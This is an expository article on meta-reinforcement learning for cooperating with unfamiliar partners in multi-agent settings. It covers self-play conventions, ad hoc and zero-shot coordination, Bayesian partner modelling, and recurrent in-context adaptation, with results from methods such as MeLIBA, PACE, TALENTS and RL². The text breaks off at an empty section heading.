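# Meta-learning for adapting to new partners in multi-agent reinforcement learning

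## Why agents trained together fail with strangers, and what meta-learning adds

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by acting. It observes its surroundings, chooses an action, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring more reward. Its policy gives the probability of each action based on what it has observed, and its return is the sum of rewards over an episode, often with later rewards discounted. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in the same environment, so the value of one agent's action depends on what the others do. If they all receive the same reward, the problem is cooperative, and the obvious approach is to train the whole team together.

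Agents trained together can become very good, but often only with each other. If one is replaced with an equally skilled agent from another training run, the team's score may collapse. One proposed remedy is meta-learning, which trains a system on many tasks so that it learns how to adapt to a new one. Here, the agent practises with many partners to learn how to adapt to new ones.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a NeurIPS workshop paper, presented cooperation as a research field in its own right. One of the central goals it named was to build machine agents with the capabilities needed for cooperation. It listed understanding first among these, followed by communication, commitments and institutions. An agent that can work only with the partners it trained with has few of these capabilities. The limitation also matters in practice, because cars from competing manufacturers share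 roads and programming assistants from competing companies already work on the same code.

### The cooperative problem in symbols

The standard model of the cooperative case is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as a tuple

$$\langle \mathbb{I}, \mathbb{S}, \{\mathbb{A}_i\}, T, R, \{\mathbb{O}_i\}, O, H, \gamma \rangle .$$

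Here $\mathbb{I}$ is the set of agents and $\mathbb{S}$ is the set of world states. At each step, every agent $i$ picks an action from its set $\mathbb{A}_i$, and these actions form a joint action $\mathbf{a}$. The function $T(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a})$ gives the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ under joint action $\mathbf{a}$, and $R(s, \mathbf{a})$ is the reward the whole team shares. Agents do not necessarily see the state itself, but each receives an observation from its set $\mathbb{O}_i$, and $O$ gives the observation probabilities. The horizon $H$ is the number of steps, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later rewards.

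A single observation may reveal little, so an agent does better to remember its history $h_i$, the sequence of its own actions and observations so far. A local policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$ maps this history to action probabilities. A solution to the Dec-POMDP is a joint policy, made up of one local policy for each agent, and the best solution has the highest expected return $J(\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n)$. The problem is called decentralised because each agent acts on its own history alone. Amato notes that the most common methods still pool information during training, then restrict each agent to its own history when it acts.

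Notice what the definition leaves out. It scores $\pi_1$ together with $\pi_2$, and gives no credit for how $\pi_1$ would do with anyone else.

### Self-play and its conventions

Self-play trains an agent with copies of itself or with one fixed set of partners. For two agents, it maximises $J(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ over both policies at once. Suppose two agents each pull one of five levers without seeing the other's choice, and both get 1 if the levers match and 0 if they do not. During training, one pair settles on the second lever and another pair settles on the fourth. Both pairs then score 1 every time, which maximises the objective. But if training runs end on each lever equally often, two agents from different pairs match with probability $5 \times (1/5)^2 = 1/5$.

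Each pair has acquired a convention, an arbitrary but workable agreement on how to act. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) takes the notion from the philosopher David Lewis, who defined a convention as a self-sustaining regularity that settles a coordination problem with several possible answers. It persists because neither party gains by abandoning it unilaterally. More self-play does not help for the same reason, since an agent whose partner always pulls the second lever has no reason to learn about the fourth.

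The same failure occurs in games with more room for hidden agreements. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25, players see everyone's cards except their own and rely on a limited supply of hints. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained twelve agents with one self-play method, using three random seeds for each of four network designs. The agents averaged 23.97 points with their training partners but only 2.52 in cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. For example, one agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its new partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

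The gap between self-play and cross-play scores varies a good deal with the training method. When Hu and colleagues added a side task, predicting whether a card was playable, the average cross-play score rose to 17.65 while the self-play score hardly changed. Twenty members of a board-game club also each played one game with a self-play agent and averaged 9.15 points, compared with 15.75 with an agent whose training discouraged arbitrary conventions.

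Conventions can be more than by-products of a bad training method. They can carry information that the rules alone do not, so a stranger needs to find out which convention is in use. Fukushima and Puphal compared how often played cards failed in human Hanabi games with the failure rate predicted from a literal reading of the hints and visible cards. In a community of players that publishes and teaches its conventions, the failure rate was about 26 percentage points lower than predicted. For agents trained to read hints only literally, the difference was under 2 points. Fukushima and Puphal acknowledge that part of the human difference may come from partners who simply hint the right cards.

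This failure can also arise without self-play. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on a game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and the other must guess which, gaining 10 points if right and losing 10 if wrong. The first player can switch on a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to let the other see the animal. Without a prior agreement the light means nothing, so the sensible choice is to reveal the animal and take a guaranteed net score of 5. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used the light to mean "cat", while GPT-5.2, as the guesser, reasoned that a light naturally meant "dog". Mixed pairs scored well below 5, although the instructions had told the models to play for a high score with other models. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the safe option more often, but greater capability did not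 reliably help, as the newer GPT-5.6 Sol chose it far less often than GPT-5.2.

### Ad hoc, zero-shot and few-shot coordination

Researchers have turned the meeting of strangers into several distinct problems, and results for one do not automatically carry over to another.

Ad hoc teamwork is the oldest of these. In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) challenged the field to build a single agent that can join unknown but competent teammates and be useful to them. They proposed testing a candidate by drawing a working team from a pool, replacing a random member with the candidate, and recording the score. This is repeated with other teams and tasks, and candidates are compared by their total scores. According to *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022), the problem assumes that the learner (the agent that has to adapt)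 has had no chance to coordinate with its teammates beforehand and cannot change their policies. It also assumes that they all share a common objective, though some may have further aims.

In zero-shot coordination, as Hu and colleagues framed it, several designers build agents separately. The designers may agree on a learning rule, a general method for turning any game into a policy, but not on the resulting policies. Their agents then meet and play once, with no further training. Mirsky and colleagues count this as a special case of ad hoc teamwork. Hu and colleagues treat it as a neighbouring problem, because a zero-shot agent only needs to coordinate with agents built for the same setting, not with arbitrary teams. The ban on further learning matters more than the label, but it still allows some adaptation, because a policy that takes the history of play as input can respond to a partner's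 early moves within one long game.

Unlike zero-shot coordination, few-shot coordination allows an agent a small number of interactions with a new partner and measures how much it improves. *Towards Few-shot Coordination* (2023) introduced this setting for Hanabi, along with a measure of the score lost while an agent adapts. When existing agents were trained further with new partners, all of them, including those built for zero-shot coordination, needed millions of interactions to adapt well. The paper's explanation was that their earlier training had not taught them to adapt quickly, a deficiency that meta-learning addresses. A related variant, few-shot teamwork, gives whole teams a practice phase before the evaluation, whereas *Making Friends in the Dark* (2023) points out that ad hoc teamwork requires the agent to adapt during the evaluation.

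### Why one fixed response cannot suit everyone

A better training method can sometimes find a policy that works with every partner, which makes adaptation unnecessary. In the guessing game above, paying to show the animal works with any sensible partner. Hu and colleagues give another example with ten levers, nine of which give a reward of 1 and one a reward of 0.9. Their method, other-play, trains an agent with partners whose choices among interchangeable options are shuffled at random. An agent trained this way chooses the 0.9 lever because it is the only one that two strangers can single out, and two such agents score 0.9 together.

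The solution depends on the partner's having reasoned likewise. Against a partner who always pulls one of the other nine levers, the 0.9 lever earns nothing, however long the game goes on. And with five identical levers there is nothing to single out. Suppose a policy ignores the history and pulls lever $k$ with probability $q_k$. Its expected score per round against a partner who always pulls lever $k$ is then $q_k$. Averaged over five equally likely partners this comes to

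$$\frac{1}{5}(q_1 + q_2 + q_3 + q_4 + q_5) = \frac{1}{5},$$

whatever the probabilities are. Any gain with one partner is a loss with another.

If the same two agents play ten rounds, the policy without memory scores 2 points on average. A learner that tries the levers one after another until it gets a reward, then keeps pulling that lever, averages 8. If it also sees which lever the partner pulled, it can copy that lever from the second round on and average 9.2. This learner also follows a fixed rule, but the rule takes the history into account, so its behaviour comes to differ from partner to partner.

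### The inner loop and the outer loop

In the lever game a person can write down the right search procedure in a sentence. In Hanabi nobody knows how to, and meta-reinforcement learning tries to learn the procedure instead. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, describe an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm as a function $f$ that takes the data $\mathcal{D}$ an agent has gathered and returns the parameters $\phi$ of a policy. Engineers usually design $f$ by hand. Meta-learning gives this function adjustable parameters $\theta$ of its own,

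$$\phi = f_\theta(\mathcal{D}),$$

and trains them. The inner loop is the work of $f_\theta$ on one task, over a trial that may last several episodes. The outer loop draws many tasks, runs the inner loop on each, and changes $\theta$ so that the resulting policies earn more.

In the lever example, the agent searches for its partner's lever in the inner loop. In the outer loop, it learns that each partner sticks to one lever, that a failed lever should not be tried again, and that it should stop searching after a success. A learner starting from scratch would have to discover all this with each partner.

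The inner loop can update the network's weights with gradient steps, or it can keep the weights fixed and adapt entirely through the network's memory, which is called in-context adaptation. Beck and colleagues explain that memory can be enough because the task's identity is, for the agent, a hidden part of the state. When part of the state is hidden, the best policy depends either on the history or on a summary of it, such as the probability of each possible task given the evidence so far.

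Meta-training uses far more data than ordinary training. It also fits the learned procedure to the training tasks, possibly making it worse on others. Meta-training makes most sense for an agent that will often face new tasks.

### A partner as a task

What brings meta-learning to bear on strangers is a simple substitution. Suppose that a partner $p$ follows a fixed policy $\pi^p$. The learner does not control it, any more than it controls the weather or the layout of the room, and so can treat it as part of the environment. Jing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, write the result as

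$$T_p(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_{b} T(s' \mid s, a, b)\, \pi^p(b \mid o^p),$$

where $a$ is the learner's action, $b$ the partner's, and $o^p$ what the partner observes. The sum averages over everything the partner might do, and leaves an environment in which only the learner acts. The same averaging applies to the reward. If the partner has a memory, its history becomes one more hidden part of the state. In the lever game, a partner who always pulls the third lever turns the problem into a row of five levers of which the third pays out. Each of the five partners yields a different single-agent problem, so a probability distribution over partners is a probability distribution over tasks.

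Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul (2021), in *Learning to Cooperate with Unseen Agent via Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, who knew of no earlier study of meta-reinforcement learning in ad hoc teamwork, wrote the objective in this form. With $\mathcal{P}$ for the distribution over partners, it is

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{p \sim \mathcal{P}} \left[ \sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, b_t) \right], \qquad a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t), \quad b_t \sim \pi^p(\cdot \mid h^p_t),$$

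where $h_t$ is the learner's history and $h^p_t$ the partner's. In words: find the parameters $\theta$ that give the highest expected return over partners drawn from $\mathcal{P}$, when the learner may use everything it has seen so far but is not told who the partner is.

Without $h_t$, this would be the objective for a good compromise among the partners, and in the lever game the best compromise earns one fifth. The whole benefit of adapting comes through the history, so a learner that wipes its memory after every episode can adapt only within an episode. Beck and colleagues also allow the objective to leave out the first $K$ episodes of a trial, so the agent can take more risks when probing its partner than if its mistakes counted from the first move.

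The reduction assumes that the partner's policy stays fixed. If the partner also learned, the task would change while the learner was solving it. The partner's actions may still vary, even in response to the learner, as long as the rule that produces them does not change. Jing and colleagues impose this condition to isolate one-sided adaptation. Stone and colleagues had already observed that an agent with a fixed teammate should learn the teammate's strategy and play the best response, which is the policy with the highest return given that strategy. They also noted that the analysis becomes intricate when the teammate adapts too.

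The designer must also be able to draw training partners from the distribution $\mathcal{P}$. Nobody has a list of all the people or programs an agent may meet, so in practice $\mathcal{P}$ is whatever collection of partners the designer managed to assemble. A high value of the objective does not guarantee that the agent will do well with test partners who behave in ways that never occur in that collection.

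Finally, the learner can adapt only if it interacts with the same partner more than once. If they pull a lever only once, the learner has no history to use, and even the best adaptive policy again gets only one fifth. The history must also include the partner's actions or some trace of their effect; otherwise it is no more useful than an empty one.

### New partners and new tasks

A new "task" can mean either a new environment or a new partner, and the formulas do not distinguish the two. *Learning Task Embeddings for Teamwork Adaptation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies teams that have trained together and then face a new task, such as a warehouse with shelves at both ends instead of one. The members have to divide the work differently, but they adjust together and can still use any understanding they have built up. An agent that meets a new partner in a familiar warehouse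 knows the layout but can no longer rely on that shared understanding. Success at one kind of adaptation is therefore poor evidence of success at the other, which is why Jing and colleagues test unseen teammates and unseen layouts separately.

When a household robot does one chore after another with the same person, the task changes but the partner stays the same. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) argues that such a robot needs an explicit model of what its partner can do, which it can reuse in the next chore. Much recent work on ad hoc teamwork instead trains a policy with many partners in one fixed game. A learner can do well there by recognising which response earns reward, without learning anything about the partner that would help in a different game.

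## Working out which partner one has

Within a single game, the best possible learner is easy to describe, though usually impossible to compute. Suppose the learner knows every type of partner it might meet and how common each type is, but not which one it is facing. It can hold a belief, meaning a probability $\beta(k)$ for each type $k$, and revise it by Bayes' rule whenever the partner acts:

$$\beta_{t+1}(k) = \frac{\beta_t(k)\, \pi^k(b_t \mid h^p_t)}{\sum_j \beta_t(j)\, \pi^j(b_t \mid h^p_t)} .$$

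The new belief in type $k$ is proportional to the old belief times the probability that type $k$ would have acted as observed. The denominator is the same for every type and makes the new probabilities add up to 1. A learner that cannot see the partner's action $b_t$ can instead use the probability, under each type, of what it does see, such as its own reward.

In the lever game, each partner type starts with probability 1/5. If the learner sees only its reward, a miss on the first lever lowers that type's probability to 0 and raises the other four to 1/4. The learner misses between zero and four times before finding the right lever, with each number equally likely, so it averages 8 points over ten rounds. If it also sees the partner's pull, it knows the type after one round and averages 9.2. Knowing the type from the start would give 10, but better inference cannot recover the missing 0.8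 points because the learner has no evidence about its partner in the first round.

Partners are rarely this predictable. Suppose the partner pulls its favourite lever with probability 0.8 and each of the others with probability 0.05. After one pull of the third lever, the learner's belief in type 3 is 0.8, and after a second it is 0.985. If the second pull is of the first lever instead, types 1 and 3 tie at about 0.46 each, because the two pulls support them equally.

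### When it pays to probe

In the lever game with visible pulls, the learner gets information about its partner without giving up reward. Often, though, the learner has to act to get this information, and may lose reward by doing so. For example, suppose a game has two equally likely types of partner. A safe action gives a reward of 0.6 and reveals nothing. Guessing the partner's type gives a reward of 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong, and reveals the type either way.

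Over one round the safe action is better, because a guess earns 0.5 on average. Over two rounds, playing safe twice earns 1.2. Guessing first earns 0.5 in the first round and a certain 1 in the second, for a total of 1.5. The ideal learner takes this into account by treating its belief as part of the situation it is in. With $n$ steps left, the most it can expect to earn from state $s$ with belief $\beta$ is

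$$V_n(s, \beta) = \max_a \; \mathbb{E}\left[ R(s, a, b) + V_{n-1}(s', \beta') \right],$$

where the expectation covers what the partner may do, weighted by the current belief. The action $a$ influences the reward, the next state $s'$ and the next belief $\beta'$. An action that earns little now can still be the best one if it leads to a belief the learner can exploit later. The learner therefore needs no separate instinct for curiosity, and it probes exactly when the information is worth its cost in the time that remains.

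An agent trained only for immediate success does not learn to probe, because the guess scores 0.5 and the safe action scores 0.6. Heavy discounting has the same effect. If the second round is discounted by a factor of $\gamma$, guessing is better only when $0.5 + \gamma > 0.6(1 + \gamma)$, or $\gamma > 0.25$. The longer the delay between a probe and its benefit, the closer to 1 the discount factor has to be.

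### Learning the belief with a network

In all but small games, the learner cannot list all types or solve the equation for every possible belief. In *Deep Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Learning*, Zintgraf, Devlin and colleagues (2021) proposed MeLIBA, a method that meta-learns approximations of both the belief and the policy that uses it.

An encoder, a recurrent network that reads the history of play, summarises the partner in two hidden variables. One, $m$, stands for the partner's permanent character. The other, $m_t$, stands for its current state of mind and can change at every step, for instance to count how often the learner has cooperated. The encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each, so it also expresses how uncertain it is. A second network, the decoder, has to predict the partner's future actions from these variables. In outline, the two networks train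 to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(m, m_t \mid h_t)} \left[ \log p(b_{t:H} \mid s_t, m, m_t) \right] - \mathrm{KL}\left( q(m, m_t \mid h_t) \,\|\, q(m, m_t \mid h_{t-1}) \right).$$

Here $q$ is the encoder's belief. The first term rewards good predictions of everything the partner does from now to the end of the game. The second penalises large changes in the belief from one step to the next, so the old belief serves as the starting point for the new one, as in Bayes' rule. The policy trains separately with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Its input includes the belief's means and variances, so it can act differently when the belief is uncertain.

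The first test was Chicken, a competitive game in which two drivers head for each other and each may swerve. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 8, two swervers get 1 each, and both drivers lose 1 if they crash. The game lasted 13 rounds, and the opponent swerved only after the learner had swerved once, twice or three times in a row, depending on the opponent's type. The best plan is to keep swerving until the opponent swerves too, which reveals its type, and then to go straight whenever it is about to swerve. MeLIBA learned this plan. Its permanent variable separated the three types within one or two steps, and its temporary variable tracked the number of swerves. A version without the temporary variable failed. But RL², a recurrent policy with no explicit belief, also learned the best plan, so the Chicken results are no reason to prefer the belief model over plain memory.

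In the second game, Treasure Hunt, two agents collect coloured coins and take them to matching banks. Two of the three possible partners prefer one colour and the third alternates, so the learner does best by collecting the coins its partner will leave. MeLIBA scored 10.1, RL² scored 7.7, and a policy that could not adapt scored 1.3. A simple classifier could identify the partner's type reliably from MeLIBA's hidden variables but only partly from RL²'s memory.

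Accounting for uncertainty does not seem to explain this advantage. A rival method, LIOM, gives its policy one random sample from the belief instead of the whole belief, so the policy cannot take account of how uncertain the belief is. LIOM did badly in Chicken but matched MeLIBA in Treasure Hunt. Unlike RL², both MeLIBA and LIOM are trained to predict the partner. In both experiments, the test partners were the same three hand-written types that Zintgraf and colleagues had used in training, and the learner could see everything they did, so the results do not show how well these methods adapt to unfamiliar types or to partners they can only partly observe.

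### When the partner is out of sight

The updates so far require the partner's actions, or at least the state of the world, and a robot that sees only its immediate surroundings has neither. *Making Friends in the Dark* handled this case with tables of transition and observation probabilities for each known team and task, but the tables limited it to environments with fewer than 5,000 states. *RecBayes* (Ribeiro, Oren and colleagues, 2025) replaced the tables with a recurrent classifier. The learner first trains a separate policy for each known combination of team and task, and records its actions and observations. The classifier then learns to identify the combination from such a recording, and during play its output replaces the Bayesian belief. It needs training recordings labelled by team and task, but never the full state or the teammates' actions.

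The test games were a foraging task and a pursuit task on grids with up to 970,200 states, in which the learner saw only the 5 × 5 squares around it. The classifier eventually identified the correct team and task in every setting. Ribeiro and colleagues scored the learner on a scale from 0 for random play to 1 for an original team member. It scored above 0.9, which they count as near-optimal, in 21 of 24 comparisons. That scale is generous because random play is extremely slow. In the large pursuit game with an unknown task, one version of the learner scored 0.89 but needed 59 steps on average, while an agent of the same design that knew the task needed 16.

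The way the learner acts on its belief may explain part of such losses. It mixes the stored policies in proportion to their probabilities:

$$\pi_t(a) = \sum_k p_t(k)\, \pi^k(a).$$

Each $\pi^k$ is a response to a partner whose type is already known. In the one-round guessing game, both responses are guesses, so the mixture gets an expected reward of 0.5 and never takes the safe action, which gives 0.6. It also wouldn't use a step to identify the partner, because none of the policies it mixes needs that information. Such a mixture works well when ordinary play reveals the partner anyway.

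### Rewarding the learner for identifying its partner

A learner trained for return over several episodes has, in principle, every reason to probe. Whether it ever discovers how to is another matter, because the whole sequence of probing, interpreting the result and changing course has to work before any of it earns reward. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Peer Adaptation with Context-aware Exploration*, dealt with this by paying for the first step directly. Their method, PACE, trains an identifier that reads the history and gives a probability to each partner in the training pool. The learner's reward at each step becomes

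$$r = r^{\text{task}} + c \cdot P(\text{true partner} \mid \text{history}),$$

so it earns more when its own behaviour has produced a history that gives the partner away. The weight $c$ shrinks to zero over training, and at test time the bonus is gone, since nobody can tell the learner who its new partner is.

The cooperative test was a version of Overcooked, a cooking game, with nine recipes. The learner prepares ingredients on one side of a counter and the partner delivers dishes on the other. Each partner handles only the ingredients and dishes of its favourite recipe. A wall hides half of the kitchen, so the learner has to walk around it to see what the partner is doing there, which earns no reward. Over five episodes with each of nine test partners, PACE had an average success rate of 0.553. The other methods, including a recurrent policy that remembered all earlier episodes, reached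 at most about 0.11.

Removing only the bonus cut PACE's success to 0.173, although the learner still had the identification task and trained for return over all five episodes. It learned never to visit the hidden room, whereas the full version went there about once per partner. The long horizon also mattered, since even with the bonus the learner did not explore when the discount factor was 0.9, which reduces a reward 50 steps away to about half a per cent of its value.

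Ma and colleagues varied the horizon in Kuhn poker, a three-card game in which players see each other's cards only if neither folds. A learner that trained for 20 games with each opponent earned the most in the first 20 games of the test, at 0.029 per game. Over 150 games it averaged 0.046 per game, while a learner that had trained for 150 games with each opponent averaged 0.053. The second learner gave up early winnings to see its opponent's cards more often, much as in the two-round guessing game.

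A drawback of the identification bonus is that it rewards telling partners apart even when the difference does not matter. Two partners may walk differently but call for the same response, and PACE still earns a bonus for distinguishing them until the bonus's weight has faded. The method also assumes a pool of training partners with known identities. In a trial with ten people, PACE succeeded in about half of the episodes and the comparison method in 7%. This is encouraging, but ten people are too few to show how well PACE copes with the variety of human play.

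### Partners who change their strategy

Bayes' rule in its simple form assumes that the partner's type never changes, so after a long history the learner is slow to notice a change. The noisy lever partner, for example, pulls its favourite lever 80% of the time. If it pulls the third lever twenty times and then changes its favourite to the first, the learner needs twenty pulls of the first lever just to consider the two types equally likely.

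Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration*, built a method called TALENTS around this problem. It first learns a compressed description of strategies from recorded games between many agents, again by predicting their actions, and groups these descriptions into clusters. The learner then trains with artificial partners generated from each cluster, and is told which cluster the partner comes from. With a new partner it has to work this out, so it keeps a weight $w_c$ for each cluster and updates it in two steps:

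$$\tilde{w}_c \propto w_c \exp(-\eta\, \ell_c), \qquad w_c \leftarrow (1 - \alpha)\, \tilde{w}_c + \frac{\alpha}{K} .$$

The loss $\ell_c$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that cluster $c$ gave to the partner's actual move, $\eta$ is a learning rate and $K$ is the number of clusters. If $\eta = 1$, the exponential equals that probability and the first step is Bayes' rule. The second step, called fixed share, spreads a fraction $\alpha$ of the total weight evenly across the clusters, so that no cluster's weight falls close to zero. In the lever example with $\alpha = 0.05$, even after twenty pulls of the third lever, two pulls of the first are enough to make it the favourite again. However, the learner can never become completely certain of a partner who stays the same.

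TALENTS then acts on the cluster with the largest weight. Li and colleagues tested it in a harder version of Overcooked with twelve held-out partners trained to have particular preferences. It averaged 431 over four kitchens, compared with 323 for GAMMA, which also trains with generated partners but does not sort them into types, and 195 for a single response trained on the whole population. In the kitchen with the strictest division of labour, however, TALENTS scored 28 and the single response scored 70. Li and colleagues suspect that preparing for many kinds of partner hurts performance where only one division of tasks works. When they replaced the partner halfway through a game, a version without the sharing step kept responding to the first partner's strategy and lost reward in the second half. In an online study with 119 participants, teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than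 teams with either of the other agents.

PACE handles a change of partner more bluntly, by erasing its history when its score drops well below its best so far. When the partner changed after five of ten episodes, its success rate was 0.435, compared with 0.553 when the partner stayed the same. Because the rule depends only on the score, a run of bad luck can also trigger it.

In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026) found that language-model agents carrying out skills that last many steps may correctly judge what a partner is doing and yet continue with a plan made under an old belief. Their agent holds a Bayesian belief over a fixed library of skills. Before each update, it checks how probable the partner's recent actions were under the skill it currently considers most likely. If that probability is very low,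 it may stop and make a new plan. Simpler rules, such as replanning at regular intervals, could reach similar rewards in Overcooked, but needed more than 100 new plans per episode. The advantage of their method is therefore mainly that it replans less often, which matters when every plan requires a call to a language model.

### When the partner is none of the known types

All these methods can choose only among types, clusters or skills that come from training. In *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015), a theoretical study of beliefs over types, the results on when beliefs become correct require the true types to be among the hypothesised ones, because an agent cannot assign probability to a type that is not on its list. Ribeiro and colleagues likewise exclude unknown teams from the problem they address.

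If the partner's type is missing from those the learner considers, the learner can become confident in a wrong prediction rather than just uncertain. Suppose it expects a noisy lever partner with one favourite, but the actual partner strictly alternates between the second and fourth levers. After the first round the learner favours the second lever, just as the partner moves to the fourth. After the second round the two levers are tied as the likely favourite, so the learner picks one of them at random. From then on it matches half the time in odd rounds and misses in every even round, each time with more than 90% belief in the wrong lever. Over ten rounds it scores 2.2 points on average, hardly better than the 2 points from random pulls, although the partner is perfectly predictable.

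Bayes' rule hides the problem because it only compares the types with each other. If all of them predict badly, the one that predicts least badly still gains probability, and dividing by the denominator makes the beliefs add up to 1. The denominator is the probability that the learner gave to what actually happened, so if it is low again and again, the list of types is probably wrong. Goel and colleagues' contradiction test uses a similar quantity, but it leads the agent to another skill from the same library. The test also assumes that the partner would carry out each skill much as the agent would, so a familiar skill done in an unfamiliar way may look like a different one.

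Li and colleagues make a stronger claim for TALENTS, writing that its regret bounds ensure that a truly novel strategy only reduces performance to that of the best response to the closest training strategy. The bound limits how far the learner falls behind the best sequence of clusters chosen in hindsight with a limited number of switches. But the loss in their algorithm measures how well a cluster predicts the partner's actions, and does not directly measure points in the game. Two strategies can agree on most actions and differ on the one that matters, so the closest cluster may still be a poor guide to playing with the partner. A fuller account of the method, *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), makes the more modest claim that the agent adapts to new partners "in a similar strategy space". This fits the experiment better, since the held-out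 partners came from the same kind of preference training as some of the partners whose games TALENTS had learned from.

The most direct evidence comes from PACE. Ma and colleagues kept the same test partners and the same number of training partners (18), but reduced the number of different favourite recipes among the training partners.

| Recipes among the training partners | Success rate with test partners |
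|---|---|
| 9 | 0.553 |
| 6 | 0.486 |
| 4 | 0.392 |
| 2 | 0.193 |

If the test partners' favourite recipes are spread evenly over the nine, a learner that always succeeded with the two recipes it had trained on and never with the others would score 2/9, or 0.22. The observed score of 0.193 is lower, so it is no evidence that the learner could serve a partner with an unfamiliar favourite. The score of 0.553 with all nine recipes in training therefore measures adaptation to new partners with familiar favourites.

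Learners adapt better when new behaviour resembles the old. In a chase game, Ma and colleagues trained PACE against prey that followed four routes and tested it on four others. It scored −3.93, compared with −4.34 for the best alternative and −2.82 for responses designed separately for each test case. The learner still has to follow the prey when the route is new, but a new recipe requires a dish that it may never have had reason to make.

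A learner that forms no belief about its partner still depends on what it has practised. *Collaborative Decision-Making in Ad Hoc Teams* (Nigam, 2026) describes a method that never tries to identify the partner. In each situation, it compares the values that all the policies in a stored library assign to each action, counting only the learner's own contribution to the team's reward, and takes the action with the highest value. It can therefore combine parts of several policies when the partner matches none of them. According to Nigam, this works when the library contains at least some relevant skills, but can struggle when it contains none.

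## Adapting through memory

A learner that has a memory and is trained to use it can also adapt without a list of partner types, a library of responses or an explicit belief. The standard design is a recurrent network, which at every step combines its new input with a hidden state, a vector of numbers carried over from the previous step. In November 2016, *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues) and *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues) turned this design into a general method of meta-reinforcement learning. The method is called RL² after the first paper, and Zintgraf and colleagues later compared it with their belief model. Both 2016 papers dealt with single-agent tasks, but the method also applies to new partners if each partner is treated as a task.

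In symbols, with $z_t$ for the hidden state,

$$z_t = g_\theta(z_{t-1}, o_t, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1}), \qquad a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid z_t).$$

An ordinary policy receives only the observation $o_t$. Here the network also receives its last action $a_{t-1}$ and the reward $r_{t-1}$ that followed, so it can connect its actions with their results. Duan and colleagues add a marker for the end of an episode. The weights $\theta$ stay fixed during play, so anything the network has learned about its current partner must be stored in $z_t$.

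The hidden state carries over between episodes while the task stays the same, and the training program erases it when the task changes. The outer loop maximises the total reward over all episodes of a task. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the result as learning at two speeds, slow in the weights and fast in the hidden state.

### One training episode

Charakorn and colleagues, for example, used a lever game that again has five levers and gives 1 point for a matching pull. But a player may not repeat a lever until it has pulled all five, and each scripted partner repeats its own fixed order. The learner sees the current step number but not the partner's pulls.

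Suppose the training program draws a partner with the order 2, 4, 3, 5, 1 and sets the hidden state to zero. The first step has no previous action or reward, so the network receives placeholders. It assigns each lever a probability and samples lever 3. The partner pulls lever 2, and the reward is 0.

At the second step the input includes "lever 3" and "reward 0", and the new hidden state can record that lever 3 is wrong for the first position in the partner's order. The learner now pulls lever 4, as the partner does, and earns a point. When the partner starts its order again at step 6, a well-trained network avoids lever 3, and it pulls lever 4 again at step 7. An untrained network's hidden state has received the same information, but the network does not yet use it to choose levers better.

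The episode ends after 50 steps. The training algorithm, PPO, then compares the reward that followed each action with the reward the network had predicted, and adjusts the weights to make the better-than-expected actions more probable. It carries this correction back through the hidden states, so the point earned at step 7 also strengthens the weights that stored the success at step 2. Then the program clears the hidden state and draws another partner.

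Nobody tells the network the partner's order or how to search for it. But a learner that ignores its rewards matches one pull in five on average, whatever sequence it plays, so the only way to earn much more is to use the hidden state. Charakorn and colleagues trained for 9 million steps in this game, or 180,000 episodes, to get a learner that adapts within 50 steps at test time, when its weights no longer change.

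### What the networks learned in single-agent tasks

Duan and colleagues first tested the method on bandit problems, in which each lever gives a reward with its own unknown probability. With five levers and ten pulls, the trained network averaged 6.7 points, compared with 5.0 for random play and 6.6 for the Gittins index, a strategy mathematicians derived for such problems. With 50 levers and 500 pulls, the network averaged 438.9 points, fewer than the Gittins index's 463.7.

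To investigate this gap, Duan and colleagues trained the same network to imitate recorded choices of the Gittins strategy, and it then performed as well as that strategy. The network could therefore represent a better search than the one reinforcement learning had found in the outer loop. When a recurrent learner adapts badly to a partner, its memory may be too small, but the outer-loop training may also have failed to find a better strategy that the network could represent.

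When Wang and colleagues removed the reward from the network's inputs in their bandit tasks, performance dropped to chance. They also stress that the learned procedure fits the structure of the training tasks and may differ greatly from the algorithm that trained it. In the lever game, part of this structure is that the order repeats after five pulls.

In a maze experiment by Duan and colleagues, the network visited each maze twice during training. In new mazes of the same size, it took 52.4 steps to reach the target on its first successful visits and 39.1 on its second, though it occasionally forgot where the target was. On the third, fourth and fifth visits, which went beyond its training, it took between 42.6 and 43.9 steps, so it retained most of what it had learned but stopped improving.

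### The early test with partners

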